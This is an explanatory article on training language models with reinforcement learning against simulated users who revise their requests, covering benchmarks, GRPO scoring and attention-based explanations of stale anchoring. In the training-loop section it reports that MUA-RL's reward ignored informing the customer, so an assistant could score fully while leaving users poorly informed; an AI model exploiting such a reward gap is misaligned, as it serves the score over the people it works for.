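# Multi-turn reinforcement learning with simulated users who revise their requests mid-task

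## What does it mean to train on conversations in which the request changes?

Multi-turn reinforcement learning with simulated users trains a language model on whole conversations instead of single answers. The model acts as an assistant, and a second program, the simulated user, plays the human. This program is usually another language model, and it follows a goal that the assistant cannot see. The two exchange messages until the task ends, and training then adjusts the assistant's behaviour using a score for the outcome. In most such training, the simulated user's goal is settled from the start. Real people add to a request, correct it or take parts of it back while the assistant is working, and a small body of research, most of it from 2026, aims to prepare models for these changes.

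A user asks for a hotel in Lisbon for three nights, under 150 euros, with breakfast and near the station. The assistant searches and finds two candidates. The user reads them and writes "make it Porto".

When the user changes the city from Lisbon to Porto, the three nights, the price limit and the breakfast still apply, although the user has not repeated them. "Near the station" now means a station in Porto, so the two Lisbon candidates no longer qualify and the assistant has to work out which hotels do. If the assistant had already reserved a room in Lisbon, the message would also imply a cancellation that the user never mentioned. The current request, meaning what the user wants after all revisions so far, is a three-night stay in Porto with all the old conditions.

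An assistant can get this wrong in two opposite ways. One is stale anchoring, which means acting on an instruction that the user has replaced or withdrawn, such as by continuing to quote Lisbon hotels. The other is over-updating, which means dropping conditions that the revision left in force, such as by offering a room in Porto at 190 euros without breakfast. A crude fix for one error tends to cause the other. For example, a model that follows only the latest message will stop offering hotels in Lisbon, but it will also ignore the earlier request for breakfast.

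Few studies combine online reinforcement learning (the model learns from conversations that it generates during training), a simulated user, and frequent revisions. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces 181 web-browsing tasks full of revisions, but uses them only to test models. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trains on dialogues in which users keep changing the rules, but the users' lines are scripted, and the model learns first to imitate good answers and then to prefer them over bad ones.

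When researchers run reinforcement learning against a live simulated user, that user seldom changes its mind. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) let their simulator choose among seven moves, such as revealing a fact or confirming a proposal. The prompt marks one of these moves, "change_mind", as rare. In a run with detailed logs, it made up 2.02% of 154,219 user reactions, or roughly one per five conversations if the run was as large as the one it replicated. Under the same prompt, the simulator may not state anything outside its written instruction, so even these few changes probably seldom altered the user's goal. Findings about revisions and findings about reinforcement learning with simulated users therefore come mostly from different experiments, and applying a result from one group to the other is an inference.

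### Disclosure, revision and task switch

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) gives the most exact definitions. It defines the user's intent at turn $t$ as a task $f_t$ (such as finding a hotel), a set of details $C_t$ (such as city, nights and price), the subset $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ that the user has revealed so far, and the answer $y_t$ that would be correct at that turn.

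In a disclosure, the user reveals a detail they had in mind all along, so the revealed subset grows while $f_t$ and $C_t$ stay the same. In a revision, the user keeps the task but changes at least one detail they had already revealed, so $c_{i,t} \neq c_{i,t-1}$ for some $i$. In a task switch, $f_t$ changes while some details carry over.

Tack and colleagues restrict revision to swapping one value for another, and their checks reject any edit that adds or deletes information. Users do more than swap. Zhang and colleagues include additions and conditional replacements; Varshney and Yadav include withdrawals. Applied to the hotel, the full set looks like this:

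| Change | What the user writes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "I should have said, I use a wheelchair" | The goal is the same; the assistant knows more of it |
| Addition | "Actually, a pool would be nice, only show me those" | A new condition joins the old ones |
| Replacement | "Make it Porto" | One value gives way to another |
| Conditional replacement | "If Lisbon has nothing under 150 euros, make it Porto" | The search results decide which city applies |
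| Withdrawal | "Forget the breakfast" | A condition lapses and nothing takes its place |
| Task switch | "Now find me a train there" | New task; the destination carries over |

Conditional replacement is the only type in which the message does not contain the new request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user who wanted a daytime flight will accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over 150 dollars more. The agent has to read the fares on the page to determine which instruction applies.

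Varshney and Yadav keep two lists for each conversation, one of active rules and one of "tombstones", the rules that the user has revoked or superseded. They need the second list because a model may keep following a rule after the user revokes it. But revoking a rule does not forbid the behaviour. After "forget the breakfast", a hotel that serves breakfast is still acceptable, and since many hotels do, finding one doesn't show whether the assistant noticed the withdrawal. Varshney and Yadav therefore count only those revoked rules that the untrained model's answers satisfy by chance at most 10% of the time.

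Disclosures and additions are hard to tell apart. "With a pool" is a disclosure if the user wanted a pool from the beginning and an addition if they have just thought of it. The assistant sees only the words and should do the same thing in both cases. Benchmark design makes the distinction even harder to draw. Zhang and colleagues make their dynamic tasks by splitting a complete task into conditions and holding some back for later. They screen out messages that read like fragments of the original instruction, but an addition made this way is still close to a disclosure. Replacements and withdrawals are the cleaner test because they require the assistant to stop doing something.

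Users also complain about the assistant's mistakes without changing their request, as when one says "No, I said Porto". In the multi-turn sessions analysed in *PersonaForge* (2026), users signalled an error in 38.7% of cases, most often because the assistant had lost track of the context. That figure measures how often people have to correct an assistant, so it is weak evidence of how often they change their minds.

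### The training loop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, describe their system as the first to put simulated users inside reinforcement learning for tool-using agents. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, followed a month later with a set of training environments on the same principle. With the hotel example filled in, and a revision added, the loop runs as follows:

1. The simulated user receives a hidden goal: the Lisbon hotel with its conditions, and an instruction to switch to Porto after seeing some candidates.
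2. It writes an opening message, which may reveal only part of the goal.
3. The assistant takes its turn. It can call tools, for instance a search of a hotel database, read what comes back, call more tools, and then reply.
4. The simulated user reads the reply and writes its next message, which may answer a question, object to a proposal or revise the request. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the user ends the conversation or it reaches a limit (30 turns in *MUA-RL*).
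5. A verifier, a program that checks the end state, compares the bookings in the database with the correct ones and gives the finished conversation a single score, 1 or 0.
6. The learning algorithm compares several conversations about the same task and shifts the assistant towards the choices it made in the better ones.

A rollout is one complete conversation of this kind, and a whole-conversation reward is the single score given at the end. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used 165 retail and airline tasks, running eight rollouts of each at a time with GPT-4o as the user. The original tasks also required the assistant to tell the user certain facts, but the model had trouble learning correct tool use until the researchers dropped that condition from the reward. An assistant in their set-up could therefore receive the full reward for making the right booking while leaving the customer poorly informed.

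In *MIMESIS* (2026), as in the two systems by Zhao's groups, the training calculation includes only what the assistant writes. The assistant can still read the user's messages and the output of tools, so the model practices responding to a change such as "make it Porto" but not requesting one.

Open-ended conversations have no database to check, so Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, have two language models grade each finished conversation from 0 to 10 and average the grades. The graders see the user's hidden intent, which the assistant never sees.

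### A hidden goal that moves

This loop is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives rewards but sees only signs of the state. Tack and colleagues take the user's intent $\mathcal{I}_t$ as the hidden state. At turn $t$, the user writes a message $u_t$ based on the latest change in that intent and the history $h_{t-1}$. The assistant observes $o_t = (u_t, h_{t-1})$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The intent then becomes $\mathcal{I}_{t+1}$. The reward $R(a_t, y_t)$ depends on the correct answer at turn $t$, though in their benchmark they compute it only for the last turn.

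Suh and colleagues use nearly the same set-up, except that each conversation has one fixed intent. Everything the user writes is then about that intent, and an assistant does well by accumulating clues. When the intent can change, some earlier clues become false. The assistant must judge which clues no longer hold after a new message, and the user rarely says so explicitly.

What triggers the change also matters. Tack and colleagues schedule every change before the conversation begins, so the assistant can neither cause nor prevent one. A real traveller may well switch to Porto because the assistant has reported that Lisbon is full. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what happens after each action. Under that description, the assistant's replies help shape the revisions it will face.

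### How the score changes the model

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the DeepSeekMath project. It needs no second network to predict how well a conversation is likely to go. It runs a group of $G$ rollouts from the same starting point and measures each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

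Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. If two of eight hotel conversations end with the right room in Porto and six do not, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes everything the assistant wrote in the successful rollouts more likely and everything it wrote in the failures less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for diverging from the starting model keep the changes small.

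If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A single success among eight gets +2.65, so a rare good rollout has a large effect on training when the model usually mishandles a kind of revision. But the same advantage applies to every turn in the rollout, including both a sensible search in Lisbon, made before the user changed the city, and the booking at the end.

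### Why single prompts give no practice

Tack and colleagues observe that developers still train and test language models mostly on single prompts that fully specify the task. Varshney and Yadav find the same in work that trains models on instructions a program can check. Every instruction in such a prompt applies, so a model earns full reward whether it obeys all the text or works out which instructions still apply. Training on these prompts therefore can't favour the second behaviour.

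Splitting a prompt over several turns only partly prepares a model for requests that change. If a user gives the city, then the price, then the breakfast requirement, the combined messages still make one valid prompt. But "Lisbon" followed by "make it Porto" is a contradiction unless the reader takes the order into account. A single prompt also contains none of the model's own earlier work, so single-prompt training never puts the model in the position of having just recommended a page of Lisbon hotels when the user switches to Porto. Tack and colleagues measured clear losses in accuracy when they turned single prompts into conversations with changing requests.

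### Before language models

Reinforcement learning with simulated users predates large language models. In 2000, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert treated spoken dialogue as a decision process and used a simulated user to train a system to find a good strategy. In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda, which was a stack of things still to say. After each system turn, the user could add a constraint to the goal, change a constraint's value, effectively withdraw it by changing the value to "don't care", or leave the goal unchanged. The probability of each could depend on events such as the system finding no match. They trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 simulated dialogues, giving it 20 points for success and deducting one point per turn. Forty people then tried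 it, and 145 of their 160 dialogues ended with a correct venue. This trial hardly tested how the system handled revised requests, however, because every task had a solution and the callers had little reason to change course.

Changing goals became a research target with the dialogue state tracking challenges, contests in which programs had to infer from a recorded phone call what the caller wanted at each turn. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes the first of these contests in which callers' goals could change, for instance from Chinese to Italian food. About 40% of the dialogues contained a change, nearly always of the type of food. The organisers provoked many of these changes by having some callers find more than one restaurant and others ask for a kind that did not exist, then pick another. The simplest baseline tracker kept whichever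 value the speech recogniser had assigned the highest confidence so far. If a caller said "Chinese" clearly and later said "Italian" less clearly, the tracker kept "Chinese", an early case of stale anchoring. The contest covered only tracking, because the programs worked on recordings and could not ask the caller questions or influence what came next.

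## How much do models lose when the request changes during a conversation?

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on a set of school maths problems, and all nine scored 16 to 22 percentage points lower when a simulated user reached each problem through two disclosures, two revisions and two task switches than when the complete problem arrived in a single message. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Most of its loss came from the task switches. With only the two revisions, it still solved 97.0%.

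These figures, like the others below, come from benchmarks that test finished models. They show how large a problem training would have to fix.

### Disclosure alone

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the starting point for this work, tested only disclosure. It split instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces for a simulated user to reveal over the conversation. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. The simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds at most one piece per turn, such as the hourly rate or the target.

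Laban and colleagues found that average performance across 15 models and six kinds of task fell by 39% when they split an instruction over several turns instead of giving it all at once. Dividing the instruction into pieces did little harm in itself, since models kept 95.1% of their performance when they received all the pieces together as a bulleted list. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because the assistant could attempt an answer after every turn and the researchers counted its best attempt.

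They also ran every conversation ten times. A model's 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model often solves a task in one conversation and fails it in the next, which would give GRPO the groups with both successes and failures that it needs.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the loss to a mismatch between what users write and how models interpret it. The simulated user makes this worse by not objecting to the assistant's wrong guesses when a real person might. Rewriting the input to make the intent clearer recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, which suggests that the models could solve the tasks but had misread them.

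Newer models do slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun on recent models in which the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Laban expected steeper drops with users who change their minds mid-conversation. He also co-authored the benchmark by Tack and colleagues, which adds such users.

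### Building the conversation backwards

A benchmark for changing requests needs a correct answer to the final version of each request, and writing these answers by hand takes a lot of work. Tack and colleagues instead take a single-turn problem with a known answer, use it as the final state of the conversation, and invent an earlier history that leads to it.

One of the source questions is about an ancient village in a National Historic Landmark that dates back to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet, and lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. GPT-5.1 first separates the task (name the village) from the three details. To create a revision, it makes up a false value for one detail, such as A.D. 1400, which the user later corrects to 1350. To create a task switch, it makes up a question the user might have asked beforehand, such as which landmark near Santa Fe preserves an ancient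 village with a walking trail. Disclosures need no made-up content because the user can hold some details back.

A scheduler then spreads these events over the turns. The false date has to appear before its correction, the user has to finish describing one task before moving to another, and by the last turn the user has supplied every original detail. Templates turn the schedule into messages, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that".

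After the last turn, the source benchmark's verifier checks the result. For maths it compares numbers, for database queries it runs the query, and for software repairs it runs the project's tests. Details invented for an earlier task could change the right answer and make this check unreliable, so GPT-5.1 solves the final problem with and without them, and the researchers discard most conversations in which the two answers differ.

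### Losses by domain

Tack and colleagues applied the method to 200 maths problems from GSM8K, 100 database questions from BIRD-SQL, 100 search questions from BrowseComp+ and 50 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. The table gives accuracy (%) for seven of the nine models, with a single message and after six changes.

| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
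| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

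The maths results are the most uniform and the most striking, because these models have already almost mastered the problems themselves. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before each reply did not help. On GSM8K conversations where the request changed, it scored 82.0% with reasoning and 83.0% without. Models lose more on harder problems. Without the expert hints that come with BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 3.6% in single messages and by 9.0% in conversations.

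Conversations in which the request changes are also longer, but a test by Tack and colleagues offers decent evidence that length doesn't cause the losses. GPT-5.1 solved 87.0% of four-turn maths conversations with one change of each type. It solved 87.5% when three turns repeating earlier messages were added, and 82.0% when three more changes were added instead. However, the repeated messages may also have helped by reminding the model what the user wanted.

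### Which changes do the damage

The totals mix three kinds of change. Tack and colleagues also tested them separately, with each kind occurring twice. These are GPT-5.5's scores:

| Changes in the conversation | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Disclosures | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
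| Task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 solved four fewer of 200 GSM8K problems after two revisions and 23 fewer after two task switches. GPT-5.1 similarly scored 96.5% after revisions and 87.0% after switches. Task switches are harder because the model has to drop the old question but keep the old details that still apply. Models did even worse when the user disclosed or revised more details after the switch, which required them to combine details from before and after it.

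The middle columns are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's score on BrowseComp+ fell from 65% to 46% with disclosures alone, but only to 57% when the user also revised the request and switched tasks. On BIRD-SQL, it did better with all three kinds of change than with task switches alone. With 100 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so small differences between these scores mean little.

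Revisions, then, seem to do fairly little harm in this benchmark. They are also about as easy as revisions get, since each swaps one value for another and the message is usually worded as a correction. On GSM8K, accuracy declined gradually in all four models tested as the number of revisions grew, though less steeply than with task switches. These results support Laban's forecast of steeper drops mainly for users who change tasks.

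Results from much longer conversations also suggest that models handle a replaced instruction more easily than an added one. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which users set rules for the form of the replies, such as that every reply must be snarky. When the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns, accuracy averaged over 11 mostly open-weight models returned to its first-turn level at each replacement and then declined again. When the user kept adding rules, up to three, accuracy fell by 63% on average between the first turn and the last. But the judge checked only the rules in force, so a reply that obeyed both the old rule and the new one could count as correct. The recovery therefore shows that models adopt the new rule, but not whether they drop the old one.

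### Why some coding scores are zero

Three models solved no SWE-Bench tasks after six changes. In this test the model works as an agent that searches a code repository, edits files and submits a repair. Each time it submits, the program running the test delivers the next user message instead of ending the task. The agent can make up to 100 tool calls per turn. GPT-5.1 often used all 100 calls or reasoned for so long that it timed out. In the runs the researchers examined, fewer than 4% of calls ran code or applied edits, and the rest searched or read files.

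GPT-5.1 solved 62% of the tasks when the user only made revisions and none when the conversation included task switches. The zero means that the agent kept failing to finish within limits the researchers chose, so it is poor evidence about whether the agent understood the request. The limits also varied by model. Tack and colleagues allowed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 200 calls per turn because these models hit the cap more readily, and with that allowance DeepSeek V3.2 lost no performance.

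GPT-5.5 scored 90% with revisions alone and 86% with a single message, a difference of two tasks out of 50 that could easily be due to chance. The extra turns also give the agent more tool calls in total and more time with the repository, which may help a model that uses them well.

Agents can fail on some versions of a request even when their average success rate doesn't change. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on five tasks, keeping each task's final requirements the same however they were presented. The agents received the requirements either directly or through one of four histories, including one that replaced a requirement and one that withdrew a requirement, and started coding only after reading everything. They succeeded in 78.8% of runs with the direct version and 78.7% with the histories. Yet in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct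 version, it failed with at least one of the histories. Some of these failures must be due to chance, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time regardless of the history would fail at least one of four runs in about 34% of cases.

### Knowing the request and acting on it

A model can fail because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because it knows and still produces the wrong answer. Tack and colleagues tested the first possibility by asking GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request at the end of each turn of a GSM8K conversation. A second model compared the reply with the actual request. GPT-5.1 was right 96% of the time when the conversation had two revisions and 82% when it had two task switches. Its accuracy on the maths problems was 96.5% and 87.0%, respectively. Both measures were lower with task switches, so on easy maths most of the loss may come from losing track of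 the request.

To test the second possibility, they gave GPT-5.5 two kinds of reminders on BIRD-SQL. Telling the model to list all applicable conditions before answering helped somewhat. An "oracle" recap, which stated the correct current request at every turn after the first, raised its score in conversations with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for single messages.

The ten points regained with the oracle recap had been lost because the model failed to track the request. The remaining five seem to come from a failure to act on it, since the model's context contained the correct request along with the outdated messages and its own earlier queries. Five questions out of 100 are within the margin of error, but the score with the oracle recap was below the single-message score for every combination of changes. Laban and colleagues found something similar when the request was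 revealed in pieces. Repeating all earlier pieces at every turn improved results by 15 to 20% but did not restore single-message performance. Better memory for instructions would therefore probably solve only part of the problem, and a reward based on the final answer doesn't distinguish between failing to track the request and failing to act on it.

### What the construction leaves out

Because the messages come from templates, a revision is easier to recognise than it would be from a real user, who might write only "make it Porto". Tack and colleagues had a language model reword the messages for BrowseComp+, but the other main results use the templates. Each turn also contains only one change, whereas a real traveller might change the city, add a pool and ask about trains in one message. Both simplifications probably make the test easier than real use.

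Scoring only the last turn misses earlier errors. An assistant that kept quoting Lisbon hotels for three turns after the user chose Porto would get full marks if it recovered by the end. And since every conversation ends in an unaltered benchmark problem, a model that had memorised the problem could answer correctly without following the revisions.

### Newer models and rejected changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested more recent models and separated the loss caused by changing a request from the loss caused by revealing it gradually. They reused 414 of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. In one, a chef buys 4 bags of onions at 50 pounds each and $1.50 a pound, which comes to $300. Partway through, the user proposes 2 bags instead, then either accepts the change, which makes the answer $150, or rejects it. In a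 control version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags without changing it.

The table shows accuracy (%) on the final answer. Each row for a single model averages that model's scores in maths, code, database queries and tool calls.

| | Single message | Disclosure only | With neutral questions | With accepted change | With rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
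| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.7 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 50.7 | 54.1 |

Models lose the most from disclosure, at 36.3 points. They lose a further 5.6 points on average from an accepted change, but two neutral questions alone account for 4.4 of those. Claude Sonnet 5 loses nothing from accepted changes. Rejected changes lead to a larger average loss of 8.1 points, even though the user ends up wanting the same thing as before. The benchmark by Tack and colleagues doesn't test for this form of over-updating, in which a model acts on a proposal the user has turned down.

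Chen and colleagues also put the proposal and the decision into a single message with the full task. Accepted changes then lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and rejected ones by 7.5, almost the same as in conversation. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from reading a text that contains two conflicting values, whether or not they appear in separate turns. The loss grows when proposals are repeated. In four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four neutral exchanges lowered it by 8.1.

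The two benchmarks give different results for disclosure. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77% on Chen and colleagues' maths problems through disclosure alone, whereas GPT-5.5 lost three points in Tack and colleagues' test, which used problems from the same source. The most likely reason is that the benchmarks split the task differently. Chen and colleagues start with a bare goal and reveal one piece at a time, while Tack and colleagues include at least one detail in the opening message and, in this comparison, allow only two further disclosures. The measured loss depends heavily on such design choices.

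*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a more open-ended task in which they question a simulated user to establish the requirements for a piece of software. The models' questions averaged 0.448 on a measure of effectiveness when the user gave explicit, detailed answers, and 0.208 when the user was a "Mind Changer" whose requirements shifted. The average was slightly lower, at 0.177, when the user was merely vague.

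## Why do models keep acting on instructions that have been replaced?

When a model keeps suggesting Lisbon hotels after the user has switched to Porto, at least three things could have gone wrong. The model may have lost the update, so its internal state no longer marks Porto as the destination. It may have kept the update but given more weight to the old instruction when writing its answer. Or it may be copying its own earlier reply about Lisbon hotels. The evidence comes from tests on models that had already been trained, mostly with scripted text, and none of it involves reinforcement learning.

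### Errors that return an old value

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test in which a prompt gives a variable a value, changes it several times among unrelated lines, and asks for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, is almost perfect when the value never changes. With two old values in the prompt, its accuracy falls from 91% in 20-line prompts to 70% in 80-line ones, and with eight it falls from 51% to 38%. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, so nearly all its errors came from choosing an outdated value rather than confusing variables. The other two answers came from elsewhere in the prompt.

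Larger models fail in the same way when the value has changed more times. When a 320-line prompt contained 64 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value in 7 of 50 cases. It answered every prompt of that length correctly when the value never changed.

When Qwen wrongly returned an old value, it always chose the more recent one if there were two, and chose the most recent 44% of the time if there were eight. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a similar drift towards older values as updates accumulate. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) instead finds that models wrongly return the earliest values. It also finds that old information interferes with memory for new information more than new interferes with old in all 39 models tested. The studies use different tests and numbers of updates, which may explain part of the disagreement.

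Mentioning an old value again can also make a model return to it, even when the message rejects that value. Guo and colleagues wrote 600 dialogues about a user's preferences, each with a message saying that an old value no longer applied. When this message came 20 to 32 messages before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value 14.8% of the time. When they moved it to within eight messages of the question, the model gave the old value 36.7% of the time. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. With a small model, a reminder such as "I no longer want Lisbon" could make the model more likely to choose Lisbon.

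### Is the update still there?

To check whether failing models had lost the current value, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They applied it at the last layer, at the point where the answer begins, in 1,200 dialogues about music, meals and learning styles with 21 possible values. When the models answered with an old value, the probe still assigned the current one a mean probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3% to 6%. These probabilities were about 7 points lower than when the models answered correctly, so some of the information fades but most of it remains.

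A flaw in the dialogues weakens this result. In half of them, the user later says they are "still thinking about" an old value when comparing options. A reader could reasonably think the user had returned to the old preference, and 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers came from these dialogues. When Guo and colleagues reworded the message to say that the old value no longer applied, old-value answers in this half fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. They did not rerun the probe on the new wording, so some of the wrong answers for which the probe found the right value may have been defensible.

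Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, found more mixed results in eight models, using dialogues about services such as hotels and restaurants. After a user changed a detail, probes could still read both the old value (87% to 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%) and the new one (89% to 94%) at the points where the user had stated them. But just before the model acted, a probe trained to tell which value was current was only 51% to 59% accurate on a controlled test. The models often did better than the probe. Llama-70B chose correctly in both versions of 72% of matched pairs, so it must have had the information in a form that the probe missed.

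The two studies may be compatible. Guo and colleagues read the last layer after a question that named the variable, while Dokme and Heck read an earlier layer, before the model had started to write the relevant detail. Models may work out which value is current only when they need it.

Loss of the current value is therefore a poor general explanation, though it seems to play a part in very small models. In Pythia-160M, roughly 40 times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, the probability a probe assigned to the current value fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 by the time of the question. With shuffled labels, the probability was at most about 0.22.

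### How the old value wins

When a language model writes a word, its attention heads determine how much information it draws from each earlier position. Each head scores every earlier position by comparing that position's "key" vector with the current position's "query" vector. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the information from those positions.

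Guo and colleagues measured how the models divided this weight between the old values and the current one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. They call this attention drift. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

To test whether attention causes the errors, they took 120 prompts that Qwen had failed and made a successful twin of each by renaming the earlier assignments, so that these belonged to other variables. All the values stayed in place. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this repaired the answer:

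$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

Here $g$ is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. An $R$ of 100 is a full repair, and a negative $R$ means the copy made things worse.

| Component copied from the successful run | Mean $R$ |
|---|---|
| Internal states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
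| Internal states in late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1 |

The high figure for late layers is partly expected, since states near the end of the computation already contain much of the finished answer. The results for the keys are more informative. Changing the old assignments' keys, which control how they match the question, closes half the gap, while changing the current assignment's key doesn't help. The error seems to come from old values competing with the new one, rather than from damage to the new one.

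Pythia-160M is small enough to test each attention head individually. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of errors on held-out examples, while removing random sets of heads corrected 8.7%. In one influential head, the current value received 75% of the attention when the model was right and 40% when it was wrong.

Correcting the key of the update fixed 93% of Pythia's errors when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. A model told to "make it Porto" can thus use Porto in its next reply and still return to Lisbon later, which a test that checks only the next reply would miss.

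### Several old values against one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a one-layer transformer, a much simplified language model. They assume that it copies the value at each position with a probability equal to the attention weight there:

$$P(v_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attention score of value $i$, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the head favours high scores.

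Suppose a traveller asked for Faro, then Braga, then Lisbon, and finally Porto. Let Porto have a score of 2 and each old city 1.5, with $T = 1$. Since $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, Porto's probability against Lisbon alone would be $7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48)$, or 62.2%. Against all three old cities, it falls to $7.39 / (7.39 + 3 \times 4.48)$, or 35.5%, even though Porto's score hasn't changed. The old cities together have the other 64.5%.

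If the current value leads each of $k$ old ones by a margin $\Delta$, its probability is

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Staying at 50% requires a margin of $T \ln k$, where $k$ is the number of old values. With $T = 1$, the margin is 1.1 for three old values and 4.2 for 64, so the preference for the newest value must grow with each revision.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In the example, Porto is still the most likely answer, at 35.5% against 21.5% for each old city. A model that always gives its most likely answer would say Porto no matter how many old cities there were, and Guo and colleagues ran most of their tests with models set up this way. Such a model makes an error only when a single old value is more likely than the current one.

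Position can cause this. Many models mark word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on each word's position. Attention scores therefore rise and fall with distance, so a nearer value doesn't always score higher. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the score follows a single wave that repeats every ten positions. A current value one position back beats an old value five positions back by about 6 to 1, but if both move five positions further away, the odds reverse. In the Pythia head described above, the strongest old value outscored the current one when the model erred, though only by 1.3 to 1. Full models combine many heads and can learn to track order, so this account explains how selection can fail without any loss of information, but it can't predict how often.

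### Redirecting attention

If models use old values because those values attract too much attention, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues used a rule-based parser to find the current and old values in each dialogue. In selected attention heads, they added a bonus $\beta$ to the current value's scores and subtracted it from the old values' scores. In the example above, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise Porto's share of attention from 35.5% to 59.9%.

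The table shows accuracy (%) on 960 held-out test dialogues. The last column shows accuracy when the researchers instead inserted the parser's answer into the conversation as a reminder.

| Model | Unaided | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
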